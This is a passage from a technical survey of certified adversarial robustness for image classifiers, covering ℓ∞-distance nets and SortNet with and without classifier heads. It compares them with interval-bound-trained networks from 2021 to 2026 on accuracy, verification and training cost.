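They also used a single ρ for the whole network. If each unit learned its own ρ, some units could act as pure maxima and others as averages over several ranks, but they expect the gradient with respect to ρ to be complicated under random sampling. The exact formula gives a simple gradient but requires finding the largest values in order, which the masks were introduced to avoid. They leave both a learned ρ and fully learned rank weights as open problems.

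## Networks with an ordinary classifier head trained by interval bounds

With the hinge loss, the six-layer ℓ∞-distance net had a certified accuracy of 33.30% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues raised this to 35.42% by replacing the last layer with a small ordinary network, the classifier head. The head takes as input the features computed by the remaining ℓ∞-distance layers.

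The motive for using an ordinary head was that a classifier only has to be stable near real images, while an ℓ∞-distance net is 1-Lipschitz everywhere. An ordinary network can be flat near the images and steep in the gaps between classes. It can also enlarge small differences between features. If two images differ by 0.1 in every feature, a further ℓ∞-distance layer cannot make any score differ by more than 0.1, while an ordinary layer can make a score differ by 1 or 10.

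In principle, though, a classifier can be 1-Lipschitz everywhere without losing robustness. Any classifier can be rewritten so that each class's score is the distance from the input to the edge of that class's region, positive inside the region and negative outside. These scores are 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞. If a prediction holds at every radius up to ε, the correct class scores at least ε and every other class at most −ε, so the margin certifies the same radius. A large enough ℓ∞-distance net can approximate these scores. A head can therefore help only by making a good classifier easier to find or by fitting it into a smaller network.

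### The certificate

Write the hybrid network as h(g(x)), where g is the extractor and h is the head. The proof has two steps.

1. The extractor is 1-Lipschitz, so a perturbation of radius ε moves no feature by more than ε. The features of every perturbed image lie in the cube of radius ε around g(x).
2. If the head predicts the correct class everywhere in that cube, no perturbation of radius ε can change the prediction.

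The second step involves only the head, so any method for certifying ordinary networks works. Zhang and colleagues use interval bound propagation (IBP). The intervals initially extend ε on either side of each feature, however deep the extractor is, and can widen only in the head.

The small network in the second section has first-layer outputs 0.4 and 0.1 for the input (0.6, 0.4, 0.7). Suppose these are the features z₁ and z₂, and a head with two hidden units computes the scores of classes A and B from them. At ε = 0.1, IBP gives the following intervals.

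| Quantity | Formula | Unperturbed | Interval at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature z₁ | | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Feature z₂ | | 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Hidden unit h₁ | tanh(4z₁ − 4z₂) | 0.834 | 0.380 to 0.964 |
| Hidden unit h₂ | tanh(4z₁ + 4z₂ − 1) | 0.762 | 0.197 to 0.947 |
| Score of A | 2h₁ + h₂ | 2.429 | 0.957 to 2.875 |
| Score of B | h₂ + 0.3 | 1.062 | 0.497 to 1.247 |

The two score intervals overlap, so comparing them does not certify class A. But h₂ contributes equally to both scores and cancels in their difference. Zhang and colleagues therefore merge the subtraction into the weights of the final layer before computing the last bound. Here the difference is 2h₁ − 0.3, which is at least 2 × 0.380 − 0.3 = 0.46, so the prediction is certified.

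The same calculation works for every radius below 0.131. The head's two layers have Lipschitz constants 8 and 3 under ℓ∞, so multiplying the constants would certify a radius of only 1.367/(2·8·3), or about 0.028, from the margin of 1.367. IBP does better because it accounts for how far tanh can fall over this particular interval.

The true radius is larger still, at 0.181, because the cube around the features contains combinations that no perturbed input can produce. At ε = 0.15, for example, the cube contains the point where both features equal 0.25, but no perturbation of that size brings the two features closer than 0.1. A tighter bounding method for the head could not close this gap, because IBP's bound on the difference is already exact over the cube.

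### The 2021 design

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues kept five ℓ∞-distance layers of 5,120 units and replaced the ten-unit output layer with an ordinary layer of 512 tanh units and a linear layer with ten outputs. The new head has roughly 2.6 million weights, about 2% of the network, and the time per training epoch stayed at 19.7 seconds.

Each head unit takes in 5,120 features, each of which may move by ε. If the absolute weights of a unit average 0.01, they sum to about 51, so at ε = 8/255 the unit's interval before the tanh extends 1.6 to either side, enough to cover most of the range over which tanh varies. Training must therefore keep the weights small or push the features far enough from the decision boundary.

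The loss, which Zhang and colleagues took from earlier work on IBP, is

κ · CE(scores) + (1 − κ) · CE(worst-case scores),

where CE is the cross-entropy and κ is a number between 0 and 1. The worst-case scores come from the bounds on the score differences. In the example, the unperturbed margin of 1.367 gives a cross-entropy of 0.23 and the worst-case margin of 0.46 gives 0.49. On MNIST, κ was 0.5. On CIFAR-10 it was 0, so the network trained only on worst-case scores.

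Zhang and colleagues combined this loss with the same ℓp relaxation schedule as for the plain net. On CIFAR-10, they increased the training radius linearly to 8.8/255, slightly above the test radius, while p was still 8, and then kept it fixed.

The interval loss is a true worst case only when p is infinite. At p = 8 the bound on the extractor's Lipschitz constant is about 195, so features may move much further than the cube allows. The hinge loss had the same mismatch. The certificate is still valid because the final network uses true ℓ∞ distances.

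### What the head added in 2021

The table compares results, in percent, for the 2021 networks with and without a head. Fashion-MNIST is a set of greyscale images of clothing in the same format as MNIST. The figures for MNIST at 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at 2/255 come from the SortNet paper by Zhang and colleagues, which lists results for both designs.

| Test set and ε | Clean, no head | Clean, head | Certified, no head | Certified, head |
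|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.66 | 98.86 | 97.73 | 97.60 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54 | 98.56 | 92.64 | 93.09 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 87.91 | 87.91 | 77.48 | 79.23 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 60.33 | 65.62 | 50.94 | 51.05 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.80 | 50.80 | 33.30 | 35.42 |

The hybrid had higher certified accuracy at 8/255 than the network without a head, but its clean accuracy was six points lower. Most of the gain came from a tighter certificate. Accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack rose only from 36.19% to 36.51%, while the gap between PGD and certified accuracy shrank from 2.9 points to 1.1.

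At 2/255 the head had the opposite effect, adding five points of clean accuracy and almost nothing to certified accuracy. Between 2/255 and 8/255, the hybrid's clean accuracy falls from 65.62% to 50.80%, while that of the hinge-trained net falls only from 60.33% to 56.80%. This is probably because the interval loss depends directly on the radius, whereas the hinge loss had degenerated into raising the average margin. Part of the hybrid's advantage at 8/255 may therefore come from its loss and not from the extra layers.

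On TinyImageNet at 1/255, the hybrid had 21.82% clean accuracy and 16.31% certified accuracy. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues reported no TinyImageNet result for a network without a head, so the hybrid's result doesn't show how much the head contributed.

### The hybrid ablation

Zhang and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 ablation at 8/255 with the head. The last column repeats the certified accuracy of the net without a head.

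| Relaxation | Identity start | Weight decay | Clean, head | Certified, head | Certified, no head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | none | 37.68% | 27.76% | 7.02% |
| yes | no | none | 37.61% | 29.71% | 32.56% |
| yes | yes | none | 48.97% | 35.02% | 32.71% |
| yes | yes | ℓ2 | 45.34% | 32.49% | 29.01% |
| yes | yes | ℓp | 50.80% | 35.42% | 33.30% |

Without any of the remedies, the hybrid still certified 27.76% of the test images. The head can probably learn a passable classifier even when the extractor hardly trains, because its ordinary weights receive dense gradients. Adding the relaxation alone raised the certified accuracy by only two percentage points, leaving the hybrid almost three points behind the net without a head.

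The identity start then raised certified accuracy from 29.71% to 35.02% and clean accuracy by more than 11 points. In the net without a head, it had added only 0.15 points of certified accuracy. The ablation doesn't show why the gains differ so much. Perhaps the identity start passes the first layer's outputs to the head nearly intact, whereas four layers with random weights discard much of the information the head needs. The ℓp weight decay added 0.4 points, about as little as before.

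### Why a better loss replaced the head

In the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the head in their own hybrid made training and certification complicated again, and that it cast doubt on whether ℓ∞-distance nets were better than conventional networks.

Certifying the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.74 seconds with the head and 1.73 without it, but the head makes certified radii harder to find. Without the head, the margin from one forward pass through an ℓ∞-distance net gives a certified radius for each image, and so the certified accuracy at every ε. An interval pass through the head tests only one ε, so finding the largest certified radius takes a search. Training also needs two more settings, κ and the training radius, and a schedule for raising the radius.

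With the follow-up's cross-entropy and clipped hinge loss, the plain ℓ∞-distance net no longer needed the head on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It reached 40.06% certified accuracy, compared with 35.42% for the 2021 hybrid, and 54.30% clean accuracy, compared with 50.80%. On MNIST at 0.3, the two had nearly equal certified accuracy, at 93.20% and 93.09%.

The new loss provides two things that previously came with the head. Its learned factor s rescales the scores for the cross-entropy, as the head's last layer does. Its hinge term uses a threshold tuned to the radius, so training again depends on ε. Because the follow-up changed both the loss and the head, it does not show whether a head would still help a well-trained extractor.

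### Heads on SortNet

The SortNet paper comes closer to answering this. Zhang and colleagues trained SortNets on CIFAR-10 with and without a 512-unit head, and certified the hybrids the same way as in 2021. The table gives the best of eight runs for each network, in percent.

| ε | Clean, no head | Clean, head | Certified, no head | Certified, head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.96 | 67.72 | 56.67 | 56.94 |
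| 8/255 | 54.84 | 54.13 | 40.39 | 39.99 |

The head raised certified accuracy by 0.27 points at 2/255 and lowered it by 0.40 at 8/255. Both differences are smaller than the spread among the eight runs without a head, which was 0.7 points at 2/255 and 1.1 at 8/255. The clearest effect is again on clean accuracy at 2/255, which rose by 1.8 points.

For TinyImageNet and 64 × 64 ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues used a head on every SortNet. The head has 512 hidden units for TinyImageNet and 2,048 for ImageNet. They also tried a larger extractor that takes several times as long to train. They tested on both datasets at ε = 1/255.

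| Network | TinyImageNet clean | TinyImageNet certified | ImageNet clean | ImageNet certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-distance net, 2022 loss, no head | 12.57% | 11.04% | not reported | not reported |
| ℓ∞-distance net with head, 2021 | 21.82% | 16.31% | not reported | not reported |
| SortNet with head | 24.17% | 17.92% | 13.48% | 9.02% |
| Larger SortNet with head | 25.69% | 18.18% | 14.79% | 9.54% |

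The plain ℓ∞-distance net is more than five points behind the 2021 hybrid on TinyImageNet, although the same kind of net had beaten the hybrid on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the 2022 training method does not suit data with many classes. A probable cause is that the clipped hinge term gives no gradient for misclassified images, which are the majority on this 200-class dataset, whereas an interval loss with cross-entropy gives a gradient for every image.

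The two ℓ∞-distance networks in the table differ in both head and loss, so the five-point difference between them can't be attributed to the head alone. A SortNet without a head, trained with a loss that also works on misclassified images, would separate the two effects, but Zhang and colleagues report no such network on either test set.

Enlarging the extractor quadrupled the training time per epoch on TinyImageNet, from 39 to 156 seconds, and raised the best certified accuracy by 0.26 points. On ImageNet the time tripled, from 715 to 2,192 seconds, and the accuracy rose by 0.52 points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that still larger networks would do better.

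## Certified accuracy compared with interval-bound training, 2021 to 2026

In 2022 the ℓ∞-distance net had the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, but not at 2/255. At 8/255 Zhang and colleagues certified 40.06% of the test images, compared with 34.97% for an ordinary network that Shi and colleagues had trained with interval bounds in 2021. At 2/255 they certified 54.12%, compared with 60.5% for COLT, Balunović and Vechev's 2020 method, which trains an ordinary network on attacks that search inside bounds on its hidden layers. Verifying COLT's networks took days, while the margin check for an ℓ∞-distance net takes seconds.

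SortNet raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 40.39% at 8/255 and, with a classifier head, 56.94% at 2/255. It also narrowly beat interval-trained networks on MNIST at 0.3 (93.40% against 93.10%), TinyImageNet (18.18% against 17.93%) and ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels (9.54% against 8.73%). Interval-bound training has since overtaken SortNet in all of these settings except CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

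### How interval-bound training improved

Training on interval bounds alone costs clean accuracy, and later methods reduced that cost in several ways.

**Shorter schedules.** Gowal and colleagues had to raise ε from zero over hundreds of epochs to keep training stable. According to Kaulen and colleagues, Shi and colleagues shortened this phase by drawing the initial weights from a narrow Gaussian so that the bounds do not explode at the start, adding a regularization term, and putting batch normalization before every ReLU. Batch normalization would invalidate the margin certificate of an ℓ∞-distance net, but it is safe in interval-bound training because its rescaling is fixed after training and the verifier can treat it as part of the affine layers.

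In 2023 Müller and colleagues introduced SABR, which computes interval bounds over only part of the allowed cube. An attack first finds a damaging input, and SABR then places a smaller box around it, moving the box inward if necessary to keep it inside the cube.

In the small network from the first section, the input was (0.6, 0.4) with ε = 0.1, the rival class scored 0.6, and the correct class never scored below 0.7. IBP's lower bound on the correct class's score was 0.5, so it could not certify the prediction. Suppose the attack finds the worst input, (0.7, 0.3), and SABR halves the radius of the box to 0.05, centring it at (0.65, 0.35). IBP over this smaller box gives a lower bound of 0.6, halfway between its bound over the full box and the true minimum.

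TAPS, which Mao and colleagues also published in 2023, builds on COLT's idea of bounding the hidden values and attacking the later layers within those bounds. It connects the gradients of the bounds with those of the attack, so that training adjusts both parts of the network together.

**Expressive losses.** In 2024 De Palma and colleagues showed that a much simpler mixture works as well. Their CC-IBP loss computes the cross-entropy from

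(1 − α) · (margins under attack) + α · (margins from interval bounds),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. MTL-IBP mixes the two losses instead of the margins. They call such losses expressive because α can move them continuously from pure adversarial training to pure IBP training. In the example, the margin is 0.1 under attack and −0.1 from interval bounds. The mixed margin is 0 at α = 0.5 and 0.098 at α = 0.01.

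The best value of α depends strongly on the radius. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) uses 0.01 for CC-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.003 on TinyImageNet, but 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Training at small radii is therefore almost entirely adversarial, with just enough weight on the interval bounds to keep the network verifiable. At 8/255, the interval bounds still account for much of the loss.

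A network trained on such a mixture usually has loose interval bounds, so certifying it takes a stronger method. Complete verifiers such as α,β-CROWN use branch and bound. They compute linear bounds on the scores, and if these are too loose, they split the problem into two cases, one where a particular ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. They repeat this until they have proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

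In 2025, Mao, Balauca and Vechev reimplemented the main methods in one library, CTBench, and searched a grid of settings for each. Kaulen and colleagues went further in 2026, using an automated search of 300 training runs per method and test setting to find the best certified accuracy at each level of clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet, their tuning raised MTL-IBP's certified accuracy from the originally published 26.09% to 30.67%, and its clean accuracy from 37.56% to 39.75%.

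**Distillation.** Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, an ordinary network of the same architecture trained only on attacks. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a term to the CC-IBP loss that keeps the student's last hidden layer close to the teacher's. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher has 88.23% clean accuracy and withstands AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, on 73.26% of the test images, but a verifier can certify only 1.2% of the first 500.

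Over six runs at 2/255, the teacher raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255 it raised clean accuracy by about a point, but certified accuracy rose only from 34.89% to 35.05%, well within the variation between runs.

AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, instead trains the student's predicted probabilities on attacked images to match the teacher's on the unperturbed images, and combines this with the plain IBP loss. The table below gives the certified accuracy, in percent, for each step. It uses the STAPS version of TAPS, whose TinyImageNet result comes from CTBench.

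| Method | Year | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP of Shi and colleagues | 2021 | 52.85 | 34.97 | 17.87 |
| SABR | 2023 | 62.84 | 35.13 | 20.46 |
| STAPS | 2023 | 62.98 | 34.65 | 22.31 |
| Best expressive loss | 2024 | 63.78 | 35.44 | 26.18 |
| MTL-IBP in CTBench | 2025 | 64.41 | 35.41 | 27.73 |
| CC-Dist | 2026 | 64.60 | 35.52 | 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 2026 | 65.08 | 35.84 | 28.19 |
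| MTL-IBP, automated search | 2026 | 64.54 | 35.27 | 30.67 |
| SortNet, for comparison | 2022 | 56.94 | 40.39 | 18.18 |

Between 2021 and 2026, the best certified accuracy of these methods rose by 12 points at 2/255 and by almost 13 on TinyImageNet, but by less than one point at 8/255. SABR passed SortNet at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet within a year.

### Results by setting

The next table compares the ℓ∞-distance net and SortNet with an earlier competing method and with the highest result for ordinary networks in the three 2026 comparisons by De Palma, Melis and Kaulen. "Margin" means the margin check, "bounds" means a fast bounding method, and "search" means a complete verifier or an exact solver with a time limit. Networks with a head need interval bounds for the head. All accuracies are in percent.

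| Test set and ε | Network | Year | Architecture | Verifier | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | ℓ∞-distance net | 2022 | fully connected | margin | 98.93 | 97.95 |
| | SortNet | 2022 | fully connected | margin | 99.01 | 98.14 |
| | IBP of Gowal and colleagues | 2018 | convolutional ReLU | search | 98.94 | 97.77 |
| | AD-CERT | 2026 | convolutional ReLU | search | 99.25 | 98.53 |
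| MNIST, 0.3 | ℓ∞-distance net | 2022 | fully connected | margin | 98.56 | 93.20 |
| | SortNet | 2022 | fully connected | margin | 98.46 | 93.40 |
| | IBP of Shi and colleagues | 2021 | convolutional ReLU | bounds | 97.67 | 93.10 |
| | IBP, automated search | 2026 | convolutional ReLU | search | 98.52 | 94.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | ℓ∞-distance net | 2022 | fully connected | margin | 60.61 | 54.12 |
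| | SortNet with head | 2022 | fully connected | bounds | 67.72 | 56.94 |
| | COLT | 2020 | convolutional ReLU | search | – | 60.5 |
| | AD-CERT | 2026 | convolutional ReLU | search | 79.21 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ℓ∞-distance net | 2022 | fully connected | margin | 54.30 | 40.06 |
| | SortNet | 2022 | fully connected | margin | 54.84 | 40.39 |
| | IBP of Shi and colleagues | 2021 | convolutional ReLU | bounds | 48.94 | 34.97 |
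| | AD-CERT | 2026 | convolutional ReLU | search | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | ℓ∞-distance net with head | 2021 | fully connected | bounds | 21.82 | 16.31 |
| | SortNet with head | 2022 | fully connected | bounds | 25.69 | 18.18 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 2021 | convolutional ReLU | bounds | 25.62 | 17.93 |
| | MTL-IBP, automated search | 2026 | convolutional ReLU | search | 39.75 | 30.67 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64, 1/255 | SortNet with head | 2022 | fully connected | bounds | 14.79 | 9.54 |
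| | CROWN-IBP | 2020 | convolutional ReLU | bounds | 16.23 | 8.73 |
| | CC-Dist | 2026 | convolutional ReLU | search | 28.17 | 13.96 |

On MNIST, interval-bound training leads SortNet in certified accuracy by 0.39 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and 0.60 at ε = 0.3. Plain IBP, the oldest interval method, gave the best result at ε = 0.3 after careful tuning. Kaulen and colleagues found that all the methods they tested reach nearly the same trade-offs at that radius, and they suspect that IBP-based training has reached its limit on this benchmark.

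The gaps are much larger on colour images at small radii, where SortNet trails in both certified and clean accuracy. At 2/255, AD-CERT leads SortNet by 8.1 points in certified accuracy and 11.5 points in clean accuracy. Tuned MTL-IBP leads by 12.5 and 14.1 points on TinyImageNet, and CC-Dist leads by 4.4 and 13.4 points on 64 × 64 ImageNet.

At 8/255, none of the ordinary networks in the three comparisons matches SortNet's certified accuracy. AD-CERT comes closest, trailing by 4.6 points in certified accuracy and 1.2 in clean accuracy. CC-Dist has slightly higher clean accuracy than SortNet, at 55.13%, but certifies only 35.52% of the test images. The 2026 comparisons do not include CIFAR-10 at 16/255, where the ℓ∞-distance net certified 29.04%, so they do not show whether its advantage grows with the radius.

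### Why the result depends on the radius

The ordinary networks differ from SortNet in architecture, training loss, verifier and amount of tuning. Experiments that vary only some of these factors help to separate their effects.

All the recent interval-trained networks in the table are convolutional, mostly versions of a seven-layer network called CNN7. SortNet is fully connected, so it has to learn from the training images which pixels are neighbours. If convolution explained the pattern, a CNN7 trained with interval bounds alone should beat SortNet at 2/255. The table compares SortNet's 2022 certified accuracies, in percent, with those from the automated search by Kaulen and colleagues. CROWN-IBP trains on tighter bounds than IBP, and MTL-IBP adds adversarial attacks to IBP training.

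| Test set and ε | SortNet | IBP | CROWN-IBP | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 56.94 | 55.99 | 60.94 | 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.39 | 35.35 | 34.41 | 35.27 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 18.18 | 21.60 | 22.20 | 30.67 |

At 2/255, plain IBP's certified accuracy is one point below SortNet's, even with a convolutional network, 300 tuning runs and a complete verifier. Convolution alone therefore does not explain the eight-point gap at this radius. Most of the gap appears only when training constrains the interval bounds less, by using tighter bounds or attacks. On TinyImageNet, plain IBP is 3.4 points ahead of SortNet, so convolution may matter more for larger images.

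This also suggests why 8/255 differs. Methods that rely less on interval bounds can keep more clean accuracy, but at 8/255 a network trained mostly on attacks is too hard to verify. De Palma's adversarially trained teacher for that radius has a clean accuracy of 78.16%, but his verifier certified it on none of the first 500 test images. Training for verifiability lowers the ordinary networks' clean accuracy far more at the larger radius. From 2/255 to 8/255, CC-Dist's average clean accuracy falls from 81.59% to 55.18%, while SortNet's without a head falls from 65.96% to 54.84%.

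#### The contribution of complete verification

For ordinary networks, the choice of verifier matters most at 2/255. The original MTL-IBP network had a certified accuracy of 51.35% with fast bounds and 63.24% with a complete verifier, a difference of 11.9 points. At 8/255 the difference was 0.8 points (34.64% against 35.44%).

With fast bounds only, this MTL-IBP network would trail SortNet by more than five points at 2/255. The highest fast-bound result that Kaulen and colleagues list for that radius is 53.97%, from an earlier version of CROWN-IBP. The comparison with MTL-IBP somewhat favours SortNet, because De Palma and colleagues chose α for a complete verifier. A larger α would tighten the interval bounds and probably raise the fast-bound result, but it would reduce clean accuracy somewhat. Still, much of the lead of ordinary networks at 2/255 depends on hours of search after training.

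At 2/255, a complete verifier could add at most 0.36 points to the certified accuracy of the best SortNet without a head. The margin check certifies 56.67% of the test images, and PGD fails to change the prediction on 57.03%.

#### Tuning effort

Retuning helps most at small radii. On TinyImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues raised SABR's certified accuracy from the original 20.46% to 28.86% by changing only its settings. At 8/255, the same search raised CROWN-IBP from its best published result of 33.38% to 34.41% and plain IBP by less than 0.1 points. It did not improve SABR or MTL-IBP. Hundreds of training runs per method brought none of them close to 40%, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain SortNet's lead at that radius.

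None of the three comparisons retunes SortNet in the same way. De Palma, like Melis and colleagues, copies the 2022 results from SortNet's designers, while Kaulen and colleagues compare only IBP-based methods. A similar search might therefore improve SortNet's results, although the gaps of 8 and 12 points at the small radii are probably too large for tuning to close.

A method can also score lower when another group retrains it. Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist in their own setup, with the same teacher as AD-CERT, and certified 59.80% of the test images at 2/255, compared with the 64.60% De Palma had reported. The most important shared settings matched De Palma's, so Melis and colleagues point to the teacher as the main remaining difference. This 4.8-point drop is larger than the differences between most of the methods published since 2023.

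Many researchers in this field also choose hyperparameters on the test images, which inflates their results. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search with 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images set aside for this purpose. The resulting networks did worse on the test images for every method at 2/255, and almost always at 8/255. Part of the drop may come from training on fewer images. The hyperparameters for the main ℓ∞-distance net result at 8/255 were also chosen on the test images.

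#### Variation between seeds

Le and Cao (2026) argue in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* that many published gains in certified accuracy are smaller than the differences between random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the training images. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST, identical except for the seed, until each reached 99.4% clean accuracy. They ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network. At ε = 0.007, the average certified accuracy was 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, while clean accuracy varied by only 0.057 points.

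They compare this spread with the largest gain in each of eleven earlier papers. Two of those gains, 2.04 and 4.64 points, match the improvements in the first two ℓ∞-distance papers. At 8/255, the first paper raised the best certified accuracy from 33.38% to 35.42%, and the second raised it to 40.06%.

The comparison is weak because Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, without any loss that rewards verifiability. Their radius is also less than a fortieth of the usual 0.3 on MNIST. Networks trained for certification vary far less:

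- Kaulen and colleagues found a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points when they trained each method with three seeds.
- De Palma's 95% confidence intervals for certified accuracy, from six runs each, extend at most 0.5 points to either side of the average for both CC-Dist and CC-IBP.
- SortNet's eight runs at 8/255 ranged from 39.29% to 40.39%.

The worst SortNet run is 3.4 points above AD-CERT's 35.84%, so variation between random seeds does not explain SortNet's lead. Seed variation could account for the ranking of ordinary networks at 8/255, though, because recent results there mostly lie between 35.3% and 35.8%.

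The choice of which run to report adds a smaller bias. SortNet's 40.39% is the best of eight runs, and CC-Dist's 35.52% comes from a first run that was better than average. Comparing SortNet's median (40.08%) with CC-Dist's mean (35.05%) gives a gap of 5.0 points, slightly more than the 4.9 between the published figures.

### Generated training data

Altstidl and colleagues studied in 2024 whether extra images from a generative model improve certified robustness. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so a network may fail on new images because it has seen too few. According to De Palma, generated images further improve SortNet's result at 8/255.

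Le and Cao list 3.95 points as the largest improvement from generated training images in Altstidl and colleagues' experiments. If that includes the SortNet experiments, SortNet gains at most 3.95 points at 8/255 and reaches no more than about 44.3%. This gain does not count towards the comparison above, because the ordinary networks in the 2026 comparisons use only the original training images. A fair test would also train AD-CERT or MTL-IBP on the same generated images.

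### Training and certification cost

Zhang and colleagues claimed a 22-fold reduction in computation for SortNet. Any such factor depends on the rival method and on whether it covers training, certification or both. De Palma measured training and certification times for CC-IBP and CC-Dist on one graphics card, and the table gives them in hours. The CC-Dist training times include training the teacher. He estimated the certification times from the first 500 test images.

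| Test set and ε | CC-IBP, training | CC-IBP, verification | CC-Dist, training | CC-Dist, verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 4.4 | 19.7 | 5.1 | 30.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 14.6 | 44.7 | 24.7 | 77.2 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64, 1/255 | 86.0 | 216.5 | 119.9 | 336.1 |

SortNet's advantage is certification speed. It certifies the CIFAR-10 test set in 8.0 seconds, or 0.8 milliseconds per image. CC-IBP takes about 0.6 seconds per image at 8/255 and 7 seconds at 2/255, roughly 800 and 9,000 times as long. CC-Dist takes about 24 seconds per image on 64 × 64 ImageNet. The hardware probably differed, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

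SortNet's advantage is less clear in training time. On CIFAR-10, its 1,800-epoch run took at most about six hours, so the full 3,000 epochs should take up to about ten hours, or twice as long as CC-IBP. A SortNet epoch takes about 12 seconds or less, compared with about 100 seconds for CC-IBP at 2/255, but CC-IBP needs only 160 epochs.

On the larger datasets, an epoch also takes less time with SortNet:

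| Training time per epoch | SortNet | Larger SortNet | CC-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 39 s | 156 s | 328 s |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 715 s | 2,192 s | 3,869 s |

The larger SortNet, which produced the results in the main table, trains about twice as fast per epoch as CC-IBP. SortNet therefore does not train 22 times faster than current competing methods, but its certification is far more than 22 times faster.

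Verifying ordinary networks can be faster than the published times suggest. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100, the total time to verify their MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208, and the ranking of the networks did not change. They recommend designing certified training so that networks can be verified with little computation, instead of using ever longer searches to certify a few more images. SortNet and the ℓ∞-distance net already meet that goal.

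Certification time matters most when a system has to certify each prediction as it makes it. A margin check adds almost no time to the prediction. A search that takes several seconds per image may be acceptable in a laboratory test but too slow for a system that handles a stream of images. The search also covers only one radius at a time, as does an interval pass through a classifier head.

### Whether the certificate or the fit limits accuracy

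A test image can go uncertified for three reasons: the network misclassifies it unperturbed, the network misclassifies it under attack, or the network resists the attack but the verifier cannot prove the prediction safe. A better certificate can help only in the third case. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images in each case. The attack is PGD for the ℓ∞-distance net and SortNet, and AutoAttack for CC-Dist, whose figures are averages of six runs.

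| ε | Network | Misclassified | Correct until attacked | Undecided | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | ℓ∞-distance net | 39.39 | 6.33 | 0.16 | 54.12 |
| 2/255 | SortNet, no head | 34.04 | 8.93 | 0.36 | 56.67 |
| 2/255 | CC-Dist | 18.41 | 10.97 | 6.19 | 64.43 |
| 8/255 | ℓ∞-distance net | 45.70 | 12.46 | 1.78 | 40.06 |
| 8/255 | SortNet, no head | 45.16 | 13.34 | 1.11 | 40.39 |
| 8/255 | CC-Dist | 44.82 | 18.78 | 1.35 | 35.05 |

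For the ℓ∞-distance net at 8/255, PGD accuracy is 41.84% and certified accuracy is 40.06%. A perfect certificate would therefore add at most 1.78 points, and a stronger attack might lower that bound. The certificate misses few of the images that withstand PGD because training with a margin loss pushes the network towards functions for which the margin is nearly exact. The network misclassifies the other 58% of test images, either without an attack or under PGD, so the classifier that training finds is the main limit on certified accuracy.

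At 8/255, even if a verifier settled every undecided image in CC-Dist's favour, the network's certified accuracy would reach only 36.40%, four points below SortNet's. The two networks misclassify nearly the same share of unperturbed images, and SortNet leads because fewer of its correct predictions fail under attack. At 2/255, faster or better verifiers could still raise CC-Dist's certified accuracy by up to six points.

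ℓ∞-distance nets fit even their training images poorly. The six-layer network in the first paper classified 65.51% of the training images and 56.80% of the test images correctly, so about 34 points of its 43-point test error were already present in training. The architecture allows a better fit in principle, since some ℓ∞-distance net can certify every CIFAR-10 training image at 8/255. Gradient descent with the hinge loss did not come close to finding such a network, and the later loss closed only part of the gap.

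De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255. Any such limitation would have to come from training, the limited size of practical networks, or poor generalization to new images, because ReLU networks can represent classifiers that IBP certifies on all the training images, as the construction in the third section shows.

He also proposes distilling an adversarially trained teacher into a Lipschitz network such as SortNet, but leaves this for future work. At 2/255 his teacher withstands AutoAttack on 73.26% of the test images, compared with at most 57.03% for SortNet without a head, so distillation could help substantially. At 8/255 his teacher withstands it on 41.62%, barely more than the 40.39% that SortNet certifies, so any benefit would have to come mainly from the teacher's clean accuracy, which is 23 points higher than SortNet's.
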